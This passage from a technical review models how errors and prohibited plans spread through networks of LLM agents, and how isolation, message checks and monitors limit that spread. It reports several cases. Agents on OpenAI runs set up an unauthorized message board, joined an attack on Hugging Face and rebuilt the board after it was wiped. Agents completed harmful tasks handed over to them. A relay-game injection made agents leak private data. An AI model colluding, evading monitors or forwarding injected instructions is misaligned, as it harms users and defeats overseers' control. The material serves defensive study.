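These figures are enough to show that the eigenvector is extended. Let v be its largest entry. The model with that entry must receive a total of 1.296v, since 1.296 is the eigenvalue. It receives less than v from itself, so at least 0.296v must come from the other two models, through links no stronger than 0.163. Their entries must therefore add up to at least 1.8v, and since neither can exceed v, neither can be below 0.8v. The IPR is then at most 0.35, close to the minimum of 0.33 for three models.

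Most of the high spectral radius reflects models keeping their own preferences, although *Contagion Networks* attributes it to preferences that travel around loops of models. Two links of at most 0.163 each can contribute no more than 0.33 to the spectral radius, so at least one model's influence on itself must be 0.97 or higher.

### How much the graph explains about shifts in values

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) studied gradual shifts in agents' values rather than errors that an agent either adopts or rejects. They took 56 human values, such as equality and national security, from a psychological survey and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about each. Another language model scored how strongly the agents' answers endorsed each value, from 0 to 10.

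To perturb one agent, the researchers added answers from several helper agents to its input. They told the helpers to strongly endorse or reject the value, whichever went against the agent's usual leaning. They then measured how far the agents at the end of the process moved, as a fraction of the intended shift. They tested chains, trees, stars, meshes and layered networks with 4 to 11 agents, all running on the small model Qwen3-8B.

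The final answers moved more when the perturbed agent was central and could reach more of the final agents. They moved less when the perturbed agent also read the output of many unperturbed agents, which diluted the helpers' influence.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these shifts with a simple formula. It multiplies the agents' measured susceptibility by the share of final agents that the perturbed agent can reach, then divides by one plus the number of agents that agent reads. Across 144 combinations of value, network and position, the formula explained 12% of the variance. The correlation between predicted and measured shifts was 0.67 in the mesh but −0.23 in the star, the layout with the most obvious hub.

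The formula doesn't use an eigenvector, so its failure is only indirect evidence about localization. Some of the unexplained variance may also be noise. In a subset of 60 combinations, the average shift was 10% of the intended shift, or at most one point on the ten-point scale. When Liu and colleagues varied the scoring model and the wording, scores for the same answer typically differed by about 0.6 points, though averaging over ten questions reduces this error.

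Some individual agents moved much further than the average. In 15 of the 60 combinations, one final agent moved by more than 30% of the intended shift, and in four it moved by more than 40%. A failure can thus be concentrated on one agent, but this did not depend on the layout. The most affected final agent moved 2.3 to 2.7 times as far as the average one in all five layouts, including the mesh, whose eigenvector is perfectly even. Random noise alone would produce some of this gap, since the largest of several measurements is always at least as large as their average.

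Susceptibility, however, made a large difference within a single layout. Liu and colleagues compared three susceptibility values in a layered network with five agents per layer. At these values, agents passed on 98%, 59% and 28% of a shift in what they read. If each layer multiplies the shift by that fraction, 94%, 21% and 2% of it remain after three layers. In the experiment, the shift likewise persisted at the first value and faded quickly at the last.

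They also tested a realistic pipeline in which one agent plans an opinion piece, another drafts it and a third revises it. Only the planner had instructions to favour a certain value, in one case detachment from worldly concerns. On a scale from 1 to 7, the outline, the draft and the final text scored 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 for detachment, compared with 3.0 at every stage without the instruction. The spectral radius is 0, as in the other one-way chains, but the planner's bias reached the final text almost intact.

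### An epidemic account with one measured step

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the epidemic model to agents that start to pursue a prohibited plan. An agent may come up with such a plan itself, other agents may adopt it, and some may later drop it. The paper's matrix K describes types of agents, such as those running on the same model, instead of individual agents. The entry for types a and b is the expected number of type-b agents that one affected type-a agent causes to adopt a prohibited plan before it drops the plan itself or someone stops it.

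The plan can set off a large cascade if the spectral radius of K is above 1. If it is below 1, the expected total number of affected agents is the sum of the entries of

(I − K)⁻¹v

where v lists the number of initially affected agents of each type. Like the earlier sums over routes, this formula does not need the leading eigenvector. If there is only one type and each affected agent leads 0.5 others astray, the expected total is two agents. At 0.95 it is twenty.

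Wu and colleagues tested a single handover between agents. In 20 scenarios, they had a modified model with weakened safeguards begin a harmful task and stop just before the decisive action. They then gave this history to another agent, told it to continue, and counted a failure only if it carried out the prohibited action. The four models in the main comparison did so in 40% to 95% of scenarios. The same models caused harm in 0% to 5% of scenarios when given a normal task and in 10% to 90% when asked directly for the harmful action.

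Agents that almost never start a harmful plan can therefore still be likely to finish one. At the measured rates, an affected agent that handed its work to three others would affect between 1.2 and 2.85 of them on average, so the cascade would grow if each newly affected agent also handed its work to three others. But no agent in the experiment passed the plan on, and Wu and colleagues did not estimate the spectral radius of K. They ran each scenario only once per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

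They also recount an incident in which OpenAI agents working on separate tasks shared information on an unauthorized message board. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found about 1,200 participants, of which about 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A matrix of the intended links would have contained no links between these tasks, so its eigenvector could not have identified the board.

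### A live platform with more than 100 agents

The largest of these experiments took place on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, post in a forum and message each other. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes several attacks on the platform. In one, the researchers sent a single agent a message disguised as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the message to it.

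The message reached all six agents in the test group. It then returned to the first one and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent chose the next target itself, so a fixed communication graph would not have shown the route. The result shows that a message can pass through six agents in a row, but not how many other agents on the platform would have forwarded it.

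In another attack, Microsoft Research manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of the comments. Applying the IPR formula to the agents' shares of the comments gives an effective number of at most seven, so the discussion was much more concentrated than its reach of 42 agents suggests. Comments are an imperfect measure of adoption, since at least one agent commented to call the thread a witch hunt, and the count leaves out any agent that believed the accusation without commenting.

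## When watching or isolating a few agents bounds the spread

Isolating an agent deletes its row and column from the influence matrix. Checking its messages weakens its links, because some of its false claims no longer get through. Observing the agent leaves the matrix unchanged, so observation limits an error's spread only if an alert leads someone to isolate or check agents in time.

According to the fifth premise, acting on the few agents with most of the eigenvector's weight bounds what happens to the rest. A simple test shows when isolating those agents does this. The test depends on the agents that remain, not on the IPR.

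### A limit on the total spread

As explained earlier, the linear model can overstate the expected spread but never understate it, so it can supply an upper limit. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, an affected agent drops the error with probability at least δ per round and passes it to a given reader with probability at most βa_ij. Agent i's chance of carrying the error in the next round is then at most

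(1 − δ) s_i(t) + β Σ_j a_ij s_j(t)

Write M for (1 − δ)I + βA. After t rounds, each agent's chance is at most its entry in Mᵗs(0). Adding up all rounds gives the sum I + M + M² + …, which converges to (I − M)⁻¹ = (δI − βA)⁻¹ if βρ(A) is below δ. Let one agent-round mean that one agent carries the error for one round. The limit is then

**expected agent-rounds ≤ 1ᵀ(δI − βA)⁻¹ s(0)**

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones that adds up the entries. Multiplying the right-hand side by δ gives a limit on the expected number of adoptions, including the seed and any agent that adopts the error more than once.

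*Network node immunization* (Avena, Gaudillière and colleagues, 2026) uses the continuous-time version of this bound, which holds for the exact SIS process and not just for its mean-field approximation. The bound can be far too pessimistic, so an error can die out quickly even in a team that fails the test. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) points out that the threshold implied by the bound is not tight for a star, and derives a better one by also tracking pairs of nodes.

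In a star with 100 workers, δ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the ratio β/δ is 0.08, which is 80% of the threshold of 0.1. If the error starts at the orchestrator, the limit is 50 agent-rounds, or 25 adoptions, and 44 of those agent-rounds are among the workers. If it starts at a worker, the limit is 6 agent-rounds. If 101 agents all read each other instead, and β is lowered so that β/δ is again 80% of the threshold, the limit is 10 agent-rounds wherever the error starts. The star therefore has a weaker guarantee against the worst starting point, even though its eigenvector is more localized.

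### Testing the agents that remain

After isolating a set of agents, the operator can apply the same test to the matrix of the remaining agents. If β times its spectral radius is below δ, the formula gives a bound on further spread, with s(0) now the state at the moment of isolation. Any remaining agent that already carries the error counts as a seed. With β = 0.67, the value Xie and colleagues fitted to a star, isolating the orchestrator one round late would leave about 67 of the 100 workers affected.

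In the earlier example, one link joins an orchestrator and its 100 workers to a group of ten reviewers who all read each other. If we ignore that link, the largest eigenvalues of the two parts are 10 and 9. At β/δ = 0.105, the orchestrator's part is above its threshold (0.105 × 10 = 1.05) and the reviewers are below theirs (0.105 × 9 = 0.945), so isolating the orchestrator is enough. At 0.12, it is no longer enough, because the reviewers can keep the error going by themselves (0.12 × 9 = 1.08). The next table gives the smallest set that passes the test at each ratio.

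| β/δ | Agents to isolate |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | Orchestrator |
| 0.12 | Orchestrator and 1 reviewer |
| 0.2 | Orchestrator and 5 reviewers |
| 0.5 | Orchestrator and 8 reviewers |
| 1 or more | Orchestrator and 9 reviewers |

Barely passing the test gives only a weak guarantee. At 0.105, with the orchestrator isolated and the error starting at a reviewer, the formula's upper bound is 18 adoptions among ten reviewers.

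The leading eigenvector is the same in every row, with an effective number of about four agents. With three reviewers instead of ten, that number would hardly change, but isolating the orchestrator would suffice at any ratio below 0.5. Isolating one agent can also suffice when the eigenvector is perfectly even, as it is in a ring of ten agents where each reads only the one before it. Isolating any one of them turns the ring into a one-way chain with a spectral radius of 0.

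All the ratios that Xie and colleagues fitted without a defence are above 1, which puts AI agents in the last row of the table. At such ratios, any two remaining agents that read each other at full strength are enough to fail the test, so isolation passes only if it breaks every such loop. Even when a network passes, the formula gives a useful limit only if the agents drop errors fairly often. A one-way chain always passes, but for twelve agents with the values fitted to a chain (β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005), the limit is more than 10²⁷ agent-rounds.

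### How much isolation can lower the eigenvalue

If influence is equal in both directions, the eigenvalue interlacing theorem shows that removing m agents can't push the largest eigenvalue below the original network's (m + 1)th largest. Some nonzero combination of the eigenvectors for the m + 1 largest eigenvalues is zero at all m removed agents, because this imposes only m linear conditions on m + 1 coefficients. The combination's Rayleigh quotient is a weighted average of those m + 1 eigenvalues, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. The remaining network's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as this quotient, because the combination is nonzero only on the remaining agents.

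With the joining link included, the network of orchestrator, workers and ten reviewers has a second eigenvalue of 8.96. Isolating the orchestrator lowers the largest eigenvalue from 10.09 to 9, so isolating any other single agent would not have been noticeably better. The theorem is much less informative for two agents, because the third eigenvalue is 0 but isolating the best pair, the orchestrator and one reviewer, still leaves a largest eigenvalue of 8.

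In the simulated power-law network of Goltsev and colleagues, the three largest eigenvalues belong to the largest hub (18.47), the second-largest hub (about 16.4 by their formula) and a pattern spread over the whole network (about 15.3). Isolating both hubs can therefore lower the largest eigenvalue by at most 17%.

Interlacing doesn't carry over to one-way links. All ten eigenvalues of the one-way ring have an absolute value of 1, but removing one agent reduces the spectral radius to 0.

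The leading eigenvector does supply a limit of its own. Avena and colleagues describe a quantity called the shield value, which they compute from the eigenvector for any set of agents and which the fall in the largest eigenvalue can't exceed. For a single agent with a share v² of the squared weight, the tighter of their two versions comes to

fall in the eigenvalue ≤ λv²/(1 − v²)

Isolating an agent with 2% of the squared weight can thus lower the eigenvalue by at most about 2%, so an operator can rule that agent out as a useful target. But a large share doesn't guarantee a large fall. The orchestrator in the example has 48%, so the formula allows a fall of up to 93%, but the actual fall is 11%. Localization shows where isolation might help, but an operator also needs the next eigenvalues to tell how much it would help.

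Finding the best set of a given size is computationally hard in large networks. Avena and colleagues improve a standard method that repeatedly adds the node that raises the shield value most. The method tends to choose nodes that have large entries and are not linked to each other, because the shield value subtracts a term for every link inside the set. A team of 111 agents has about 220,000 possible sets of three, so a computer can try them all.

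### Removing nodes from real networks

The two real networks from which Pastor-Satorras and Castellano removed the best-connected node have very different eigenvectors. In DBpedia, a network of 3.9 million linked entries drawn from Wikipedia, 98% of the eigenvector's squared weight is on the best-connected entry and its neighbours. In Hep-Th, the network of 5,835 physicists, nearly all the weight is on a core of 19 people.

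| Network | Removed | Largest eigenvalue before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Best-connected node | 716.3 | 563.6 |
| Hep-Th | Best-connected node | 18.04 | 18.04 |
| Hep-Th | Core of 19 | 18.04 | About 14.4 |

They also simulated SIS epidemics on both networks. Removing DBpedia's hub made the epidemic much smaller near the threshold, while removing its densest core of 70 nodes had essentially no effect. In Hep-Th, removing the hub did almost nothing, but removing the core made a visible difference. The number of deleted links can't explain this pattern. The 19 physicists accounted for only 1.3% of the links in their network, yet removing them lowered the eigenvalue by a fifth.

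These results support using the eigenvector to choose which agents to isolate, but they give less support for expecting isolation to guarantee a limit on the spread. DBpedia is about as localized as real networks get, yet isolating its hub raises the threshold for β/δ by only 27%, from 0.00140 to 0.00177. Above 0.00177, the rest of the network fails the test even without the hub. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano chose the two networks as extreme cases and expect weaker effects elsewhere.

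### Cutting the network into pieces

Even if agents hardly ever drop an error, an operator can limit how many agents it reaches by cutting the network into pieces that can't communicate, because the error can't leave the piece where it starts. This holds for any β and δ. The operator needs to know about every link, but not how strong each one is. A set of agents whose removal splits the network this way is called a cut set.

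The eigenvector can be a poor guide for choosing which agents to isolate to split a network. In a two-way chain of 100 agents, its nine largest entries are next to each other in the middle, and isolating those agents leaves pieces of 45 and 46. Isolating nine evenly spaced agents instead would leave no piece larger than ten. This reduces the largest possible outbreak to a tenth of its original size, but lowers the spectral radius only from 2.00 to 1.92.

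*A map of approaches to temporal networks* (2021) makes a similar point about vaccination. The best groups to vaccinate are typically those that fragment the network. A node matters because of the group it belongs to, so ranking nodes individually can't identify the best group.

Cutting links can disrupt less work than isolating agents. In the earlier layout of ten orchestrators with nine workers each, the orchestrators have 92% of the squared weight. Isolating all ten would stop the work, but cutting only the links between them leaves ten intact teams, and an error can then affect at most ten agents.

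In a star network, the orchestrator is a cut set, because workers can reach each other only through it. Xie and colleagues use this to explain why errors planted at LangGraph's workers rarely spread. The errors reached other workers only if the orchestrator adopted them first. If the workers also share a file or a tool, errors can bypass the orchestrator. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that damage involving shared memory is much harder to undo than damage to a single agent.

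### Checking messages

A check that stops 90% of false claims on a link reduces the link's strength to a tenth. In the star with β = 0.04 and δ = 0.5, the operator could check either what the orchestrator sends or what it reads. Either check lowers the largest eigenvalue from 10 to 3.2. The table shows how each one changes the limit on agent-rounds.

| Check | Error starts at orchestrator | Error starts at a worker |
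|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 6.0 |
| On what the orchestrator reads | 19 | 2.2 |
| On what the orchestrator sends | 3.8 | 2.3 |

If the orchestrator goes wrong, checking its outgoing messages is far better than checking its incoming ones, because checking incoming messages only stops it from picking up the error again. The eigenvalue does not show this advantage.

The figure of 3.8 depends on each message having an independent 90% chance of being caught. But a checker that misses a well-worded claim once will probably miss it every time. If one claim in ten always gets past the check and the rest never do, the limit for outgoing messages rises to 6.8. Above the threshold, those claims would spread as if there were no check.

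Xie and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on checking hubs. Their safeguard splits each agent's messages into single claims, blocks those that contradict confirmed claims and sends them back for correction. This screening alone kept the error out of the final output in 89% of runs on average. Also verifying the remaining uncertain claims raised that to 93% when only hubs were checked and 94% when all agents were. Screening alone used about a third fewer tokens than screening with hub checks, and it provided most of the protection.

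The average combines layouts with very different results. The next table shows how often the error stayed out of the final output when the attacker presented the false claim as company policy or as approved by an administrator. Each figure comes from 120 runs.

| Framework | No further verification | Hubs only | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (star) | 58% | 86% | 85% |
| MetaGPT (one-way) | 85% | 88% | 95% |
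| AutoGen (mesh) | 97% | 95% | 100% |

In the star, verifying the hub's claims made a large difference, and verifying everyone's claims added nothing further. In the mesh, which has no structural hub, choosing agents by role didn't help. This fits the idea that guarding the hub works where most influence passes through it. However, there was only one comparison per layout, and the pattern didn't hold when the attacker disguised the claim as an urgent security fix instead. In that case, LangGraph kept the error out in 77% of runs under all three settings.

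Detection without blocking barely helped. With the blocking step switched off, the safeguard kept the error out in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any defence, and used nearly five times as many tokens.

The safeguard also worked when the condition for a guarantee wasn't met. In LangGraph's star, full verification lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the share of affected agents at the end from 80% to 4%. The fitted δ was 0, so the team was still above its threshold, but the growth factor fell from 1.65 to 1.07 a round. At that rate an error takes about ten rounds to double, so a short task can end before the error spreads far.

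### Watching and acting in time

The agents worth isolating may not be the ones worth watching. *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology* (2017) compares the nodes from which an outbreak would grow largest, the nodes whose removal would shrink outbreaks most, and the nodes where a sensor would detect an outbreak earliest. These can all be different, even in very small networks. *Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology* (2018) adds that the nodes that rank highest individually are probably not the best set of sensors. In a star network, for example, the orchestrator is a good place for the first sensor because every error that spreads must pass through it, but the best place for a second is wherever errors are most likely to start.

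*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) monitors the whole team instead of selected agents. It estimates an influence matrix after every turn, using four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and the agents' actions. Here, one agent influences another if the first's activity helps predict what the second does next, beyond what the second's own history predicts.

The system then computes the matrix's two largest singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different inputs, and for a symmetric matrix they are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. An alert begins when the larger singular value and the sum of the two are both growing while the relative gap between them shrinks. The system confirms the alert if the pattern persists, or at once if the pattern changes abruptly or spans several channels and a strong enough path runs through the network.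 A narrow gap means that the matrix stretches a second input pattern almost as strongly as the first, but it doesn't show whether isolating an agent would help. A two-way star with 100 workers has eigenvalues of 10 and −10, so its two largest singular values are equal, yet isolating the orchestrator stops all spread between agents.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested this on 2,908 recorded runs from four frameworks, and most of the runs included attacks. The ablation results show how much the leading value leaves out.

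| Version | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Larger singular value only | 61% | 64% |
| Messages only | 61% | 61% |
| Full system | 79% | 74% |

Leaving out the other channels did about as much harm as keeping only the leading value. An operator who builds the matrix from messages alone would lose much of the warning, regardless of which agents the eigenvector is concentrated on.

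The method may not work on a pure star, in which each worker exchanges influence only with the orchestrator. Before computing the singular values, the method divides each link by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the receiver's total incoming influence. In a pure star, this makes the two largest singular values equal for any link strengths, so the gap between them starts at zero and can't shrink. Detection would have to rely on links through shared memory or tools, or on turns in which influence runs only one way.

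CASPIAN raises an alert and identifies suspect agents, but it doesn't stop the spread. It identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of the detected cascades. It correctly identified all three agents it looks for (the origin, the main amplifier and the main relay) in only 33% to 51%, so isolating every agent it identifies would often remove a healthy one. In the codeword tests by Xie and colleagues, the number of affected agents grew from one to five in about two rounds, and an alert on the fifth would have come too late.

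Stopping the agent that caused an error is not enough to contain the error once other agents have read its output. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Airlock* with a smart-home service. A planner sends out a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and an assistant that reads it starts sending wrong commands to a lamp. A separate automation agent controls other devices without using the schedule. The table shows average results over five runs in which an alert arrived 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

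| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Replies based on the bad schedule | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Stop the whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, selective cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

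When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the alert at the source prevented all wrong commands and kept all 45 replies correct. The same action on the same agent either prevented the failure completely or did not help, depending on when it happened.

Airlock records which agent read what, so it can trace an error forward to every task that used it. Full quarantine pauses all of those tasks. The selective version looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of switches with the lowest total weight that separates the affected tasks from the actions the operator wants to protect. It counts only switches that can take effect before the action happens, and the cut changes with each failure. In the table, full quarantine does no better than stopping the team, because the assistant's shared memory had carried the error into all its later replies. In other workflows,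 Zhan and colleagues report that Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that let nothing through. Airlock needs a correct alert to start from, and it doesn't cover agents that deliberately evade its records.

Zhan and colleagues recount that monitoring had also flagged the unauthorized message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026, but nobody recognized its significance and the run continued. Staff later halted the experiments and wiped the board. Within two days, newly started agents had built a second board, which about 1,200 agents used. Isolating the most active agents on the first board would not have prevented the second, because the agents that built it didn't exist yet.

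### When the work depends on the isolated agent

The agent with the most weight is often the one the team needs most. In a star with a hundred workers, isolating the orchestrator reduces the spectral radius to 0, which keeps errors from spreading between agents. But it also leaves nobody to assign tasks or combine results, so the team can't finish its work.

Xie and colleagues measured this drawback by comparing their safeguard with two blunter defences. One replaced any message that looked unsafe with a placeholder, and the other blocked transitions between agents that broke a set of routing rules. These defences kept the error out of the final output in 79% and 76% of runs, but the teams produced a usable, error-free result in only 11% and 16%. Teams using the safeguard, which blocked individual claims and verified those from hubs, produced such a result in 91% of runs.

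Removing links can also make agents less accurate, because they hear from fewer others. Niu and colleagues calculated how many other agents each one must hear from to reach a given accuracy by majority vote. If each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an agent must hear from 16 others to be right 90% of the time. If every agent in an unweighted two-way network does so, the spectral radius is at least 16. In their example, the growth factor is then at least 0.64 if agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, so a network can be both accurate and below the threshold. If agents adopt two thirds, the growth factor is at least 1.28, and no network meets both requirements. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which would raise the number of agents needed or make 90% accuracy impossible.

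Giving one agent a different job may help more than isolating any of the agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with a project manager at the centre and eight coders who could not message each other. In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had a safety goal of catching nearly all cases and a conflicting goal of keeping costs down. Teams caught fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the difference was 59 percentage points.

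Having the manager review all work didn't reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did making the manager responsible for every safety concern. Naming one of the coders as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, and having the manager write a document of safety requirements together helped most. Across five Claude models, this combination raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone.

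An operator who followed the eigenvector of the message graph would have put the extra check on the manager. That check would have had no false claim to intercept, because the failure wasn't a spreading error. Coders kept to their own modules and often didn't test the whole program, or they saw the problem and left it to someone else. The safety lead was an outer agent in the message graph, but it had permission to edit every file, so it could directly influence the work of all the others.
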